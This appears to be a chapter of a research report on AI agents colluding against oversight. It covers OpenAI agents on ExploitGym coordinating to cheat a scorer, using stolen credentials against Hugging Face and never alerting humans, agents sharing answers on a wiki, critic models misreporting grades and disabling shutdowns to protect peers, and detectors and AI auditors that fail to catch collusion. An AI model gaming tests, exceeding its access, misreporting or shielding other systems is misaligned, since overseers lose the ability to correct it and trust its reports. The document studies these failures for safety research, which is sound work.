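On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular weakness, but the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what followed.

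About 1,200 agents found a way to contact one another, and within a week they had sent over 70,000 messages and files. In the first hours they mostly worked together on proper solutions. By 10 July, most of their messages were about ways of cheating that would work for every agent. The agents had already found the answers the test required, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They were wrong, and could have passed by handing in the answers.

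They turned to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, hoping to find information about the scorer. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on their message board at its height, over 90% quickly joined in.

The investigators had AI analysts label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five were following another agent's assignment, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators had little time to check these labels, but most agents seem to have expected the attack to help them pass their own tests. Solidarity was a common additional reason but seldom the main one.

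### Risking a task to help the others

Concern for other agents is easier to see in the experiments before the attack. Some of these could produce useful information only if an agent was willing to ruin its own chance of passing. One coordinating agent had others recruit volunteers, preferably agents with little working time left. An agent with a lot of time left hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another had promised to take part but tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told it that the result would save hundreds of others and asked it to honour its commitment, which it apparently did. In an earlier experiment, the volunteer's run ended for good, and other agents warned the group not to repeat the attempt.

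The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose. Many volunteers had already seen the answer to their task and believed the scorer would fail them for it whatever they did next. The agent that first proposed one series of experiments withdrew from its own trial minutes before finishing, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the value of the result.

But agents also gave away discoveries they had no use for, and some passed on their notes as their time ran out. The investigators saw little sign of agents leaving the work to others. In their reasoning, agents referred to the others as "peers" and to the group as a "collective". One thought it might be unfair to withhold a discovery from agents that had their own deadlines, though it noted that its task didn't tell the agents to help one another. Another realised that its contribution would be useful only after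 its own run had ended, and called it altruistic to contribute anyway.

The reporting games assumed that each system cares only about its own payoff. Even a modest wish to help a peer makes a report less likely. Suppose the critic in the first game also counts half of the writer's payoff as its own. Joint silence is then worth 0.45 to the critic instead of 0.3, and silence becomes its better choice once it thinks the writer is 11% likely to stay silent, compared with 17% before.

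### One refusal, one veto and no report

The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were doing something unintended, but few stopped because of it. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The investigators describe one agent that recognised that another agent was doing something malicious and decided to stay away from it. A different agent left Hugging Face's machines running because it thought restarting or deleting them would be ethically risky, but it kept using credentials it had no right to use.

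Agents could sometimes restrain one another. One agent had gained the means to email the owner of a private dataset, but wondered whether asking for access would be manipulative and asked the group to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), even though it had itself made one of the main breakthroughs in the attack. The first agent obeyed. Vetoes depended on the other agents having time to object. In another case, an agent allowed about forty seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none and went ahead.

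No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched all the records and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. They relied heavily on AI analysts for the search and may have missed some cases. One agent thought reporting exposed credentials wasn't its job. Others saw no way to reach anybody and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the other agents, as if the group were the proper authority.

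The agents' reasoning contained very little about hiding from people, either. They often considered how to get past automated checks, and some tried to alter records of their own conduct, but the motive the investigators saw was to fool the scorer. Most of the agents seem hardly to have thought about the people in charge, whereas Yudkowsky pictures systems that ally because people stand in their way. The immediate result for OpenAI was the same as if they had allied, since none of them warned anyone.

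### Copies with open communication

Most of Drexler's conditions favoured collusion in this attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model from the same company. They could write to one another freely and see what others had posted, and many ran for days. Only the large number of agents should have made collusion harder, but about 700 of them cooperated anyway.

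But in Drexler's scheme, having many systems helps only when a single report can defeat the plan and benefits the system that makes it. A message to OpenAI's staff might well have stopped the attack, but the agents knew of no way to send one and had no reason to expect a reward. If the reward in the reporting game is zero, a system does better by staying silent whenever the other system might stay silent too.

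The agents' interests didn't conflict, either. One agent could pass without making another fail, so they could all benefit from a general method of cheating. OpenAI hadn't given any of them the job of criticizing the others, so the incident didn't test the varied critics with opposed roles that Drexler proposes. But it is strong evidence against expecting copies of a model to restrain one another when they can talk freely and have the same goal.

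The lack of reports from 1,300 agents is weaker evidence than it would be if the agents were independent, because they are copies and their silence may reflect a single habit of one model. If each had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would be about two in a million. The copies didn't all behave identically, as the refusal and the veto show, so an overseer can't assume that every copy will join in, but shouldn't count on one of the exceptions to raise the alarm.

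It is also uncertain whether the agents cooperated because they were alike. A researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in some cases, and they may have treated other agents' requests as instructions. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. If this training was the cause, a critic built by another company might cooperate just as readily after similar training, while a copy without that training might not.

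### Shared answers on a public wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported another case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, written by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually of five questions each, and OpenAI apparently intended them to read the internet without writing to it.

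In late May, they began posting links useful for their tasks. From mid-June, they asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. Some impersonated the wiki's moderators. The posts almost stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI first appeared on the site. Von Arx and colleagues infer that the company had intervened.

Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, because the tasks were different and most of the posting had stopped about two weeks before the ExploitGym run began. Unsanctioned cooperation therefore seems to have arisen at least twice at OpenAI, though perhaps from similar training. Sharing answers also gives misleading results when a developer is testing what one agent can do alone. The researchers could read only the agents' posts, so they couldn't tell whether any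 agent had objected privately or thought of alerting its overseers.

### Critics that protect the systems they grade

Neither group included a critic whose job was to judge another system. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave language models that job and set up the tests so that a bad mark would shut the other system down. In one scenario, a critic scores twenty of another AI system's answers, which the researchers chose because they deserved to fail, and a total below a threshold puts that system out of service. In another, the critic grades a year of financial results that merit the lowest mark, which would trigger a shutdown. The critic also learns from company files or notes in its memory how well the two systems have worked together, summarized as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten.

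All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested as critics, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other system without being asked to. They misreported its results, disabled the shutdown or tried to copy the system to safety. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) quotes the project's leader, Dawn Song: "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all." Critics protected the other system more often when the two had worked well together, with rates as high as 99%, but they also did so when they recognised it as uncooperative. According to Fortune, some critics graded accurately when they thought people were watching and changed the scores when they thought they were unobserved.

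*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the study with five of the eight models, running each combination of model, scenario and relationship fifty times. In most scenarios, critics again protected better partners more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. Potter's team also got different results from Gemini when they repeated their own test, possibly because Google had changed the model. The evidence that the effect exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

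The replication also tested whether the critics were loyal to other AI systems in particular. The researchers kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI system. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The critics may have been reluctant to seriously harm a colleague, as a human examiner might be.

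This kind of leniency still gives the overseer a false mark, but it may be easier to prevent than an alliance. Potter's critics knew how well the other system had treated them and what would happen to it if it failed. The critic of the customer-records program doesn't need to know either, so the company could hide from it who wrote the code and any decisions about replacing the writer. Hiding the author would be especially useful if the critic and writer were copies, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge the same action more leniently when it appears to be their own.

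More capable models didn't consistently protect peers more. In the Qwen 3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected peers less, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. When Kimi K2.5 did protect a peer, it almost always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its reasoning and gave a justification, much as the agents in the July attack had done.

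Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. The replication records these refusals separately because they could also interfere with human oversight. But a critic that openly refuses is much less dangerous to the engineer than one that falsifies a mark, because the engineer knows to find another critic.

### Whether agents report a peer's cheating

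A critic might not protect a peer and still fail to report its misconduct. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked alongside a peer that cheated, and each agent wrote a final report. Of the agents told to expect an auditor, 31.0% mentioned the cheating, compared with 29.0% of the others. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

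The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in 90.0% of its reports when it didn't expect an auditor and 96.7% when it did. Claude Sonnet did so in 86.7% either way, and the other models in 0% to 20%. Some current models therefore report a peer most of the time, at least when they already have a report to write. The OpenAI agents in July had no obvious place to do so. Because models differ so much, an overseer could learn a good deal by testing candidates before choosing a critic.

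A model's willingness to report can also change during training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. All the agents ran the same model and shared one reward in training for the group's result. The researchers tested the model at ten points in its training, running each of three scenarios thirty times at each point. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, a company wanted its engineers to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, modelled on the July incident, other agents urged the model to join an attack.

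| Scenario | Conduct throughout training | Reporting at the first test | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent did so | All runs | At most 7% of runs from training step 100 (of 200) onward |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36% at the lowest point, 53% at the end |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% of runs at the end |

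The model kept refusing to do wrong, but in two of the three scenarios it almost stopped telling people about the problem, even though it still noticed it. In the cyberattack scenario, agents considered alerting the evaluations team in at least 97% of runs for most of the training, and in 70% at the end. In July, almost no agent considered this. The difference may be because the later experiment gave agents a team they could contact.

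Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the group. They didn't test this explanation or train a comparable model on individual rewards. The recovery in the second scenario shows that the decline isn't inevitable. Still, a company that rewards a writer and a critic jointly for finishing programs would create similar incentives. Kovařík and Carey's warning about debaters who share a reward applies here too. A critic trained this way might refuse to help hide a fault but never mention it to the engineer.

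### High prices without an agreement

Pricing experiments test whether systems that can't communicate can resist the temptation to betray one another. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), language models ran four competing firms. At the competitive price of 1.33, each firm earns about 0.08 per round. If all four charge 2.05, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns about 0.20. But if one firm then cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08. The incentives resemble the prisoner's dilemma in which a system earns most by reporting alone, but the firms compete repeatedly.

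Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple algorithms learning by trial and error sustained high prices by punishing a price cut for a while and then gradually returning to cooperation. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models also reached high prices without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and the models' written plans included concerns about price wars.

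Economists measure the result as a share of the extra profit available from perfect collusion:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Lee ran each type of market twenty times for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit. Gemini firms captured 72%, DeepSeek firms 24% and GPT firms none. The GPT firms' prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, so high prices don't always indicate successful cooperation.

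Mixing the models reduced collusion less than Drexler might hope. Overall, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones. Only the market with one model from each of the four companies was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the uniform markets of the models in them, because Gemini set high prices from the start and kept them high while its rivals priced slightly lower and earned more. Lee notes that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had also found broadly similar collusion between firms whether their models came from the same developer or different ones. Buying a critic from a second company may therefore do little to prevent collusion if that company's model tends to cooperate with others.

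Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared markets with two and three firms, all using the same model. With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98% of the extra profit available through collusion, GPT-5 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 37%. Adding a third firm reduced these shares to 36%, 27% and about 19%. Five of the six open models earned less in the two-firm markets than they would have under ordinary competition, so they were not colluding. The differences between models give some support to the view that more capable models cooperate more, while the drop with a third firm supports Drexler's point that additional participants make cooperation harder.

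The figures depend on how each experiment was set up and aren't fixed traits of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit with four firms in Lee's experiment, but only about 19% with three firms in Lee and Park's. The two experiments gave the model different instructions and different information about past rounds, and these differences evidently mattered more than the number of firms. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents that people would monitor their behaviour or their reasoning reduced collusion only marginally.

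Pricing agents also see the result of every round and profit directly when the others keep prices high, whereas a critic that ignores a fault may never find out whether the writer will return the favour. Expected future gains strongly affect whether agents collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairs of agents told to consider only immediate profit charged roughly competitive prices. A critic that reviews one program and never deals with the writer again has a similarly weak reason to cooperate, unless it already cares what happens to the writer.

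## Can overseers tell collusion from honest agreement?

Suppose five critics review the customer-records program and all five call it safe. The program may be safe, the critics may share a blind spot, or they may be colluding with the writer. The engineer sees only their reports, which would look the same in each case.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the engineer starts at even odds that the program is safe, and each critic gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the program is safe or not. A critic is then four times as likely to approve a safe program as an unsafe one, so one approval moves the odds to 4 to 1. If the critics' errors are independent, each further approval multiplies the odds by four again:

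4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1

If the five critics always answer alike, the approvals after the first add nothing. The odds stay at 4 to 1, and the engineer's chance of being wrong is one in five instead of about one in a thousand. Colluding critics would approve the program whatever it contained, so their approval would leave the odds even.

Even slight dependence among critics makes their unanimous approval much weaker evidence that a program is safe. Suppose five critics are each right 80% of the time. If they always judge independently, they all approve an unsafe program about 0.03% of the time. If they instead give one shared verdict in 10% of cases, and that verdict is also right 80% of the time, the figure rises to about 2%. Their unanimous approval is then only about 18 times as likely for a safe program as for an unsafe one.

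Unanimous approval is also weak evidence of collusion when the critics are copies. Colluding critics always approve, but honest copies would approve unanimously half the time in this example, so unanimous approval only doubles the odds of collusion. If the engineer knew that honest critics would be independent, unanimous approval would raise those odds about sixfold, because honest critics would all approve only 16% of the time. Using copies therefore makes approval less informative and collusion harder to spot.

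Overseers can learn more from faults they plant themselves, because they know what the critics should report. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends testing AI systems that check other AI systems this way, using planted failures that closely resemble real ones. In the example, honest copies would all miss a planted fault 20% of the time, while colluding critics would report none. Three misses in a row would multiply the odds of collusion by 125. But if the three faults are the same kind, a single blind spot could explain all three misses, so the overseer needs to plant varied faults.

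### How often models make the same mistakes

Real critics fall somewhere between independence and perfect copying. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure where. They had to allow for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time by chance. An established measure of similarity counts only the matches beyond that:

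(actual matches − chance matches) ÷ (1 − chance matches)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, they score 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between independence and perfect overlap. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as a match.

Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. The researchers also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A critic may therefore favour another company's system without colluding with it.

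That study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, but newer work on other tasks has found a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct minority answer that a good enough judge might have recognised.

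Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent votes a panel of models is really worth. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding similar models could never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so the odds that a unanimous verdict was right were about 10 to 1. Kohli would expect independent models that all agreed to be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

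Some of Kohli's questions also divide people, and the answer counted as right was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the AI panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent.

Using critics from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that an auditor from another model family did not share fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that models from different companies share errors because the companies train on much of the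 same public text, sometimes start from the same base models, and test their models in the same ways.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much a change of company can achieve. If two critics wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

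Suppose one critic accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average Gorbett and colleagues found in models' written answers, this would happen 2.1% of the time, about four times as often.

In one set of tests, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An overseer can therefore gain more by choosing accurate critics and testing them together than by just choosing critics from different companies.

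Gorbett and colleagues also proved that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The engineer could likewise ask two critics whether guests can read the customer records, and separately whether guests cannot. This method misses cases where both critics consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues found to be common.

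Using varied AI systems does help when they really differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best combinations of AI forecasts came from accurate models that erred in different ways. Grok 4 was especially useful because its predictions were less like those of the other leading models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a software experiment in which majority voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. Drexler's advice to use varied critics is still sound, but an overseer has to measure how much the critics differ on the kind of work they will check.

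### Shared habits or a shared plan?

None of these measurements involved collusion. The models answered separately, and none was rewarded for another's success. Still, an investigator who expected independent critics to disagree would find the models' matching errors suspicious.

Idowu and colleagues call this the problem of distinguishing coordination from correlation. To recognise coordination, investigators need to know how the systems would behave without it. Pricing researchers can calculate the competitive price and compare it with what the agents charge, but nobody can calculate how many faults an honest critic would have found in a new kind of program, especially if every available critic has had similar training.

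Intent is even harder to establish. A critic's silence results from billions of parameters adjusted in training, and investigators can rarely trace it to any one of them. If the critic stays silent only because silence earned more reward in training, it may have no internal representation of an agreement, and there may be no clear answer to whether it meant to collude.

Even messages can be hard to interpret. METR reports that agents in the July attack often seemed to immediately understand messages that had too little context for the investigators to make sense of. The investigators suggest that the agents understood each other because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Overseers could therefore read all the messages between such agents without learning what they had agreed to do.

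Overseers can learn more from experiments than from searching for intent. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying interactions under changed conditions, for example with less communication between the systems. The company could have its critic review the same hundred faulty programs twice, told once that a copy of itself wrote them and once that an unrelated system did. If the critic reports 60 faults each time, the other 40 are probably blind spots. If it reports 60 when told that the unrelated system wrote the programs but only 30 when told that its copy did, blind spots can't explain the difference, because the code is identical.

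The difference might come from tacit cooperation, or from models' leniency towards work they take to be their own. The company could separate these explanations by telling the critic that the writer will never review the critic's work. This would remove the critic's reason to stay silent if it was hoping for a favour, but not if it was merely lenient. The company could then correct the problem without determining what the critic intended.

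*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives mathematical criteria for when a group of agents behaves like a single agent pursuing one goal. The paper proposes using them to rule out such a shared goal between debaters, but only as a possible application.

### What collusion detectors were responding to

Other researchers look for collusion inside the models using probes, which are small classifiers trained to distinguish two groups of agents by the activity inside the model as each agent writes. Earlier studies reported nearly perfect results. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, investigated what the probes had learned to recognise.

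They simulated committees of three to eight agents, most of them running Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for either a fair option or one the evidence didn't support. In some committees, one or more agents had secret instructions to push the unsupported option. In another version, the agents were reviewers, much like the critics of the customer-records program, and had to decide whether to accept a code change with a hidden flaw.

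In the earlier studies, only the colluders received an instruction to collude, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction rather than collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. They also scored the detectors before the vote, because a vote for the unsupported option reveals that the agent is colluding.

The table shows the probability that each detector scores a randomly chosen guilty case above a randomly chosen innocent one. This probability is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

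| Detector | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that looks only at the votes | 0.99 after the vote | Finds nothing before the vote |
| The published probe | Close to 1 in the earlier study | 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers |
| Mohsin and Rahman's best probe | 1.00 at telling colluders from refusers | 0.61 after they removed the instruction and private messages from the agents' input |
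| A classifier that sees only features such as message length and speaking order | 0.88 at telling colluders from uninstructed agents | 0.54 at telling colluders from refusers |

Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector. It flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the agents that had refused to collude, so it would have given an overseer little help in telling them apart.

Much of the probes' large apparent advantage over monitors that read the conversation came from access to information that wasn't in it, mainly the instruction. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the unsupported option in public before the vote, so those monitors had little evidence of collusion to read.

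Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision to collude itself by giving agents the same invitation and letting each choose. By their main count, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices couldn't rely on the invitation, since every agent had received it. The probe scored 0.73 at telling colluders from refusers after the invitation was removed, so the model does seem to contain some trace of the decision.

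The probe is not yet accurate enough to use as an alarm. When Mohsin and Rahman allowed false alarms in 1% of innocent committees, its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts. If one committee in a thousand colludes, then out of 100,000 committees the probe would catch 45 of the 100 colluding ones and falsely flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be right. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons, and these are the agents an overseer most needs it to distinguish from colluding ones.

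Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to pursue the unsupported option without being instructed to. Their best probe distinguished these agents from agents trained on honest replies almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995. But at the alarm level set in the main experiment, it also flagged 21% of groups containing the honestly trained agents and 28% of groups of ordinary agents. An overseer would have to reset the alarm level for each new setting, using agents already known to be honest.

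In all these experiments, the researchers told, invited or trained the agents to collude. When they tried their probe on another team's records of agents that had started colluding openly on their own, it did no better than guessing, while a simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not instructed to collude either, so the probe results give little reason to expect that the probe would detect incidents of that kind.

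### When AI systems carry out the audit

After an incident, auditors may have far more records than they can read. METR's investigators had about 1,300 agent records, most of them very long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

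The analysts also made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The investigators think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but that no person could have done the work in the time available.

Some mistakes favoured the agents under investigation. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as something harmless. The analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the behaviour, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* how concerning the behaviour was. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analyst had played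 down the deception on purpose, and noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about.

The investigators still couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, cooperating with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted. The investigators worried that reading the records might make the analysts think about colluding. An analyst that was protecting the agents and one that had merely absorbed their point of view could write the same charitable summary. A second opinion from the same model adds little when both analysts are likely to err in the same direction. The investigators also read many passages themselves, but the analysts had usually chosen them.

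The investigators could check some of the analysts' work much more firmly. The records didn't show when each action took place, so the analysts helped build a method to estimate the times. The investigators tested it by hiding times they already knew, and the estimates were off by a median of about 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions for comparison. The investigators had no comparable record of the agents' true motives, so their account of when the agents acted is more reliable than their account of why.

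MessageBoardAuditBench tests AI auditors against the work of human ones. Its developers drew 40 findings from the report on the German wiki where OpenAI agents had shared answers, then dropped two that the available data couldn't support. They gave twelve models the wiki's logs and asked each to work out what had happened and report it in up to 3,000 words. Each model had three attempts at each of three time limits: ten minutes, half an hour and two hours. Coverage of the findings counted for 70% of the score and the quality of the summary for 30%.

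Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5%, although an older Claude model took over partway through some of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR's investigators had used, came second with 48.6%. It had scored 29% with ten minutes, so more time helped it considerably. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, partly because it was worse at choosing which findings to include. Another AI model did the grading. The developers marked a sample of the summaries before seeing the AI's marks, but they had already seen its marks for the findings when they checked them, so small differences between models mean little.

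The developers also tested whether models protected the companies that made them. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from inside an AI company. To see whether they were protecting OpenAI, the developers altered the logs so that the agents appeared to be Anthropic's. On average, OpenAI's models remained about as unlikely to conclude that the agents came from an AI company. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the source somewhat more often when the evidence pointed to Anthropic, covering 24% of the relevant findings instead of 15%, but the developers found no statistically significant bias towards any company.

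This is modest evidence against loyalty, because the comparison rested on only six findings. One reader asked whether GPT-6 Astra might have recognised its own writing style in the altered posts. The reply was that this was very possible, and that another model could paraphrase the posts first. The developers put the chance that OpenAI's models had been covering up at about 5%.

Another reader observed that the benchmark gives every model a fixed set of records, but real auditors must also notice what is missing. In the Hugging Face case, the first 285 or so records covered only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity, and the investigators got the rest by asking OpenAI.

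## Can judges tell true critiques from false ones?

Somebody has to decide whether to believe what an auditor or critic finds. The engineer with the customer-records program could reject a true critique or accept a false one. An experiment that uses only true critiques can't measure the second mistake, because a judge who believed everything would get a perfect score. Some researchers therefore have a debater or adviser argue for the wrong answer on purpose. Others use mistakes that an AI system makes unintentionally. This second method is closer to how companies use critics today, but it provides weaker evidence about a deliberately deceptive critic.

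### What the early experiments measured

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that AI critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, but the critiques weren't. The researchers counted the flaws people found, so the results support Christiano's claim that people can confirm a true critique, but don't show how many false ones they would have believed. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise, so a judge isn't necessarily better off when the writer and the critic both improve. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't explain, which left judges with no critique of those flaws to evaluate.

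Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested judges against deliberate falsehoods in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judges answered hard questions about a long text that they weren't allowed to read. Two human debaters who had read it argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. If the engineer starts at even odds, the odds that a verdict is right are about 5 to 1 after a debate and 3 to 1 after a consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

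Michael and colleagues then looked at why judges had gone wrong. The honest debater had made a mistake in 46% of the errors after debates, and the adviser had obscured the evidence in 52% of the errors after consultancies. The researchers expect debate to work better, and consultancy worse, as the experts become more skilled, because better debaters would make fewer mistakes and better advisers would obscure the evidence more successfully. Their comparison of human and AI debaters fits this, but the humans were the more skilled debaters at the time, so applying the trend to AI systems far better than people is an extrapolation.

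In 2024 experiments by McAleese and colleagues, AI critics unintentionally reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic reported fewer of these invented bugs than the critic did alone, yet caught about as many real ones. This is encouraging, because the contractors could evidently reject some false critiques without rejecting many true ones. But they were experienced programmers who could read the code under review. McAleese and colleagues also warned that an invented bug could lead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

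The error rate of OpenAI's everyday code reviewer is harder to measure. Programmers act on roughly half of its comments, but they may ignore a true comment because the fault is trivial, or change sound code to satisfy a false one.

### People who read a debate between AI systems

Current AI systems know far more than most people about obscure technical subjects, so researchers can now test judges who really are less informed than the debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for such experiments. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and wrote 100 pairs of statements about them, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s constrained an existing market, and the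 false one was that it focused on exploratory research.

Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence. They chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. One debater always had to defend the false statement, so the experiment did test deliberately false arguments, though only ones made under instruction.

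The share of participants who were right rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing in a group this small. The percentages correspond to about 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. Because most of them started with the wrong answer, a debate that only left everyone unsure and guessing again would have raised accuracy to about 50%.

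Other results from the study make a real benefit more likely. Among people who read a debate and then discussed it in groups, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading but before the discussion, although this change wasn't significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. When they pooled these participants with those who had judged alone, 61.3% were right after the debate.

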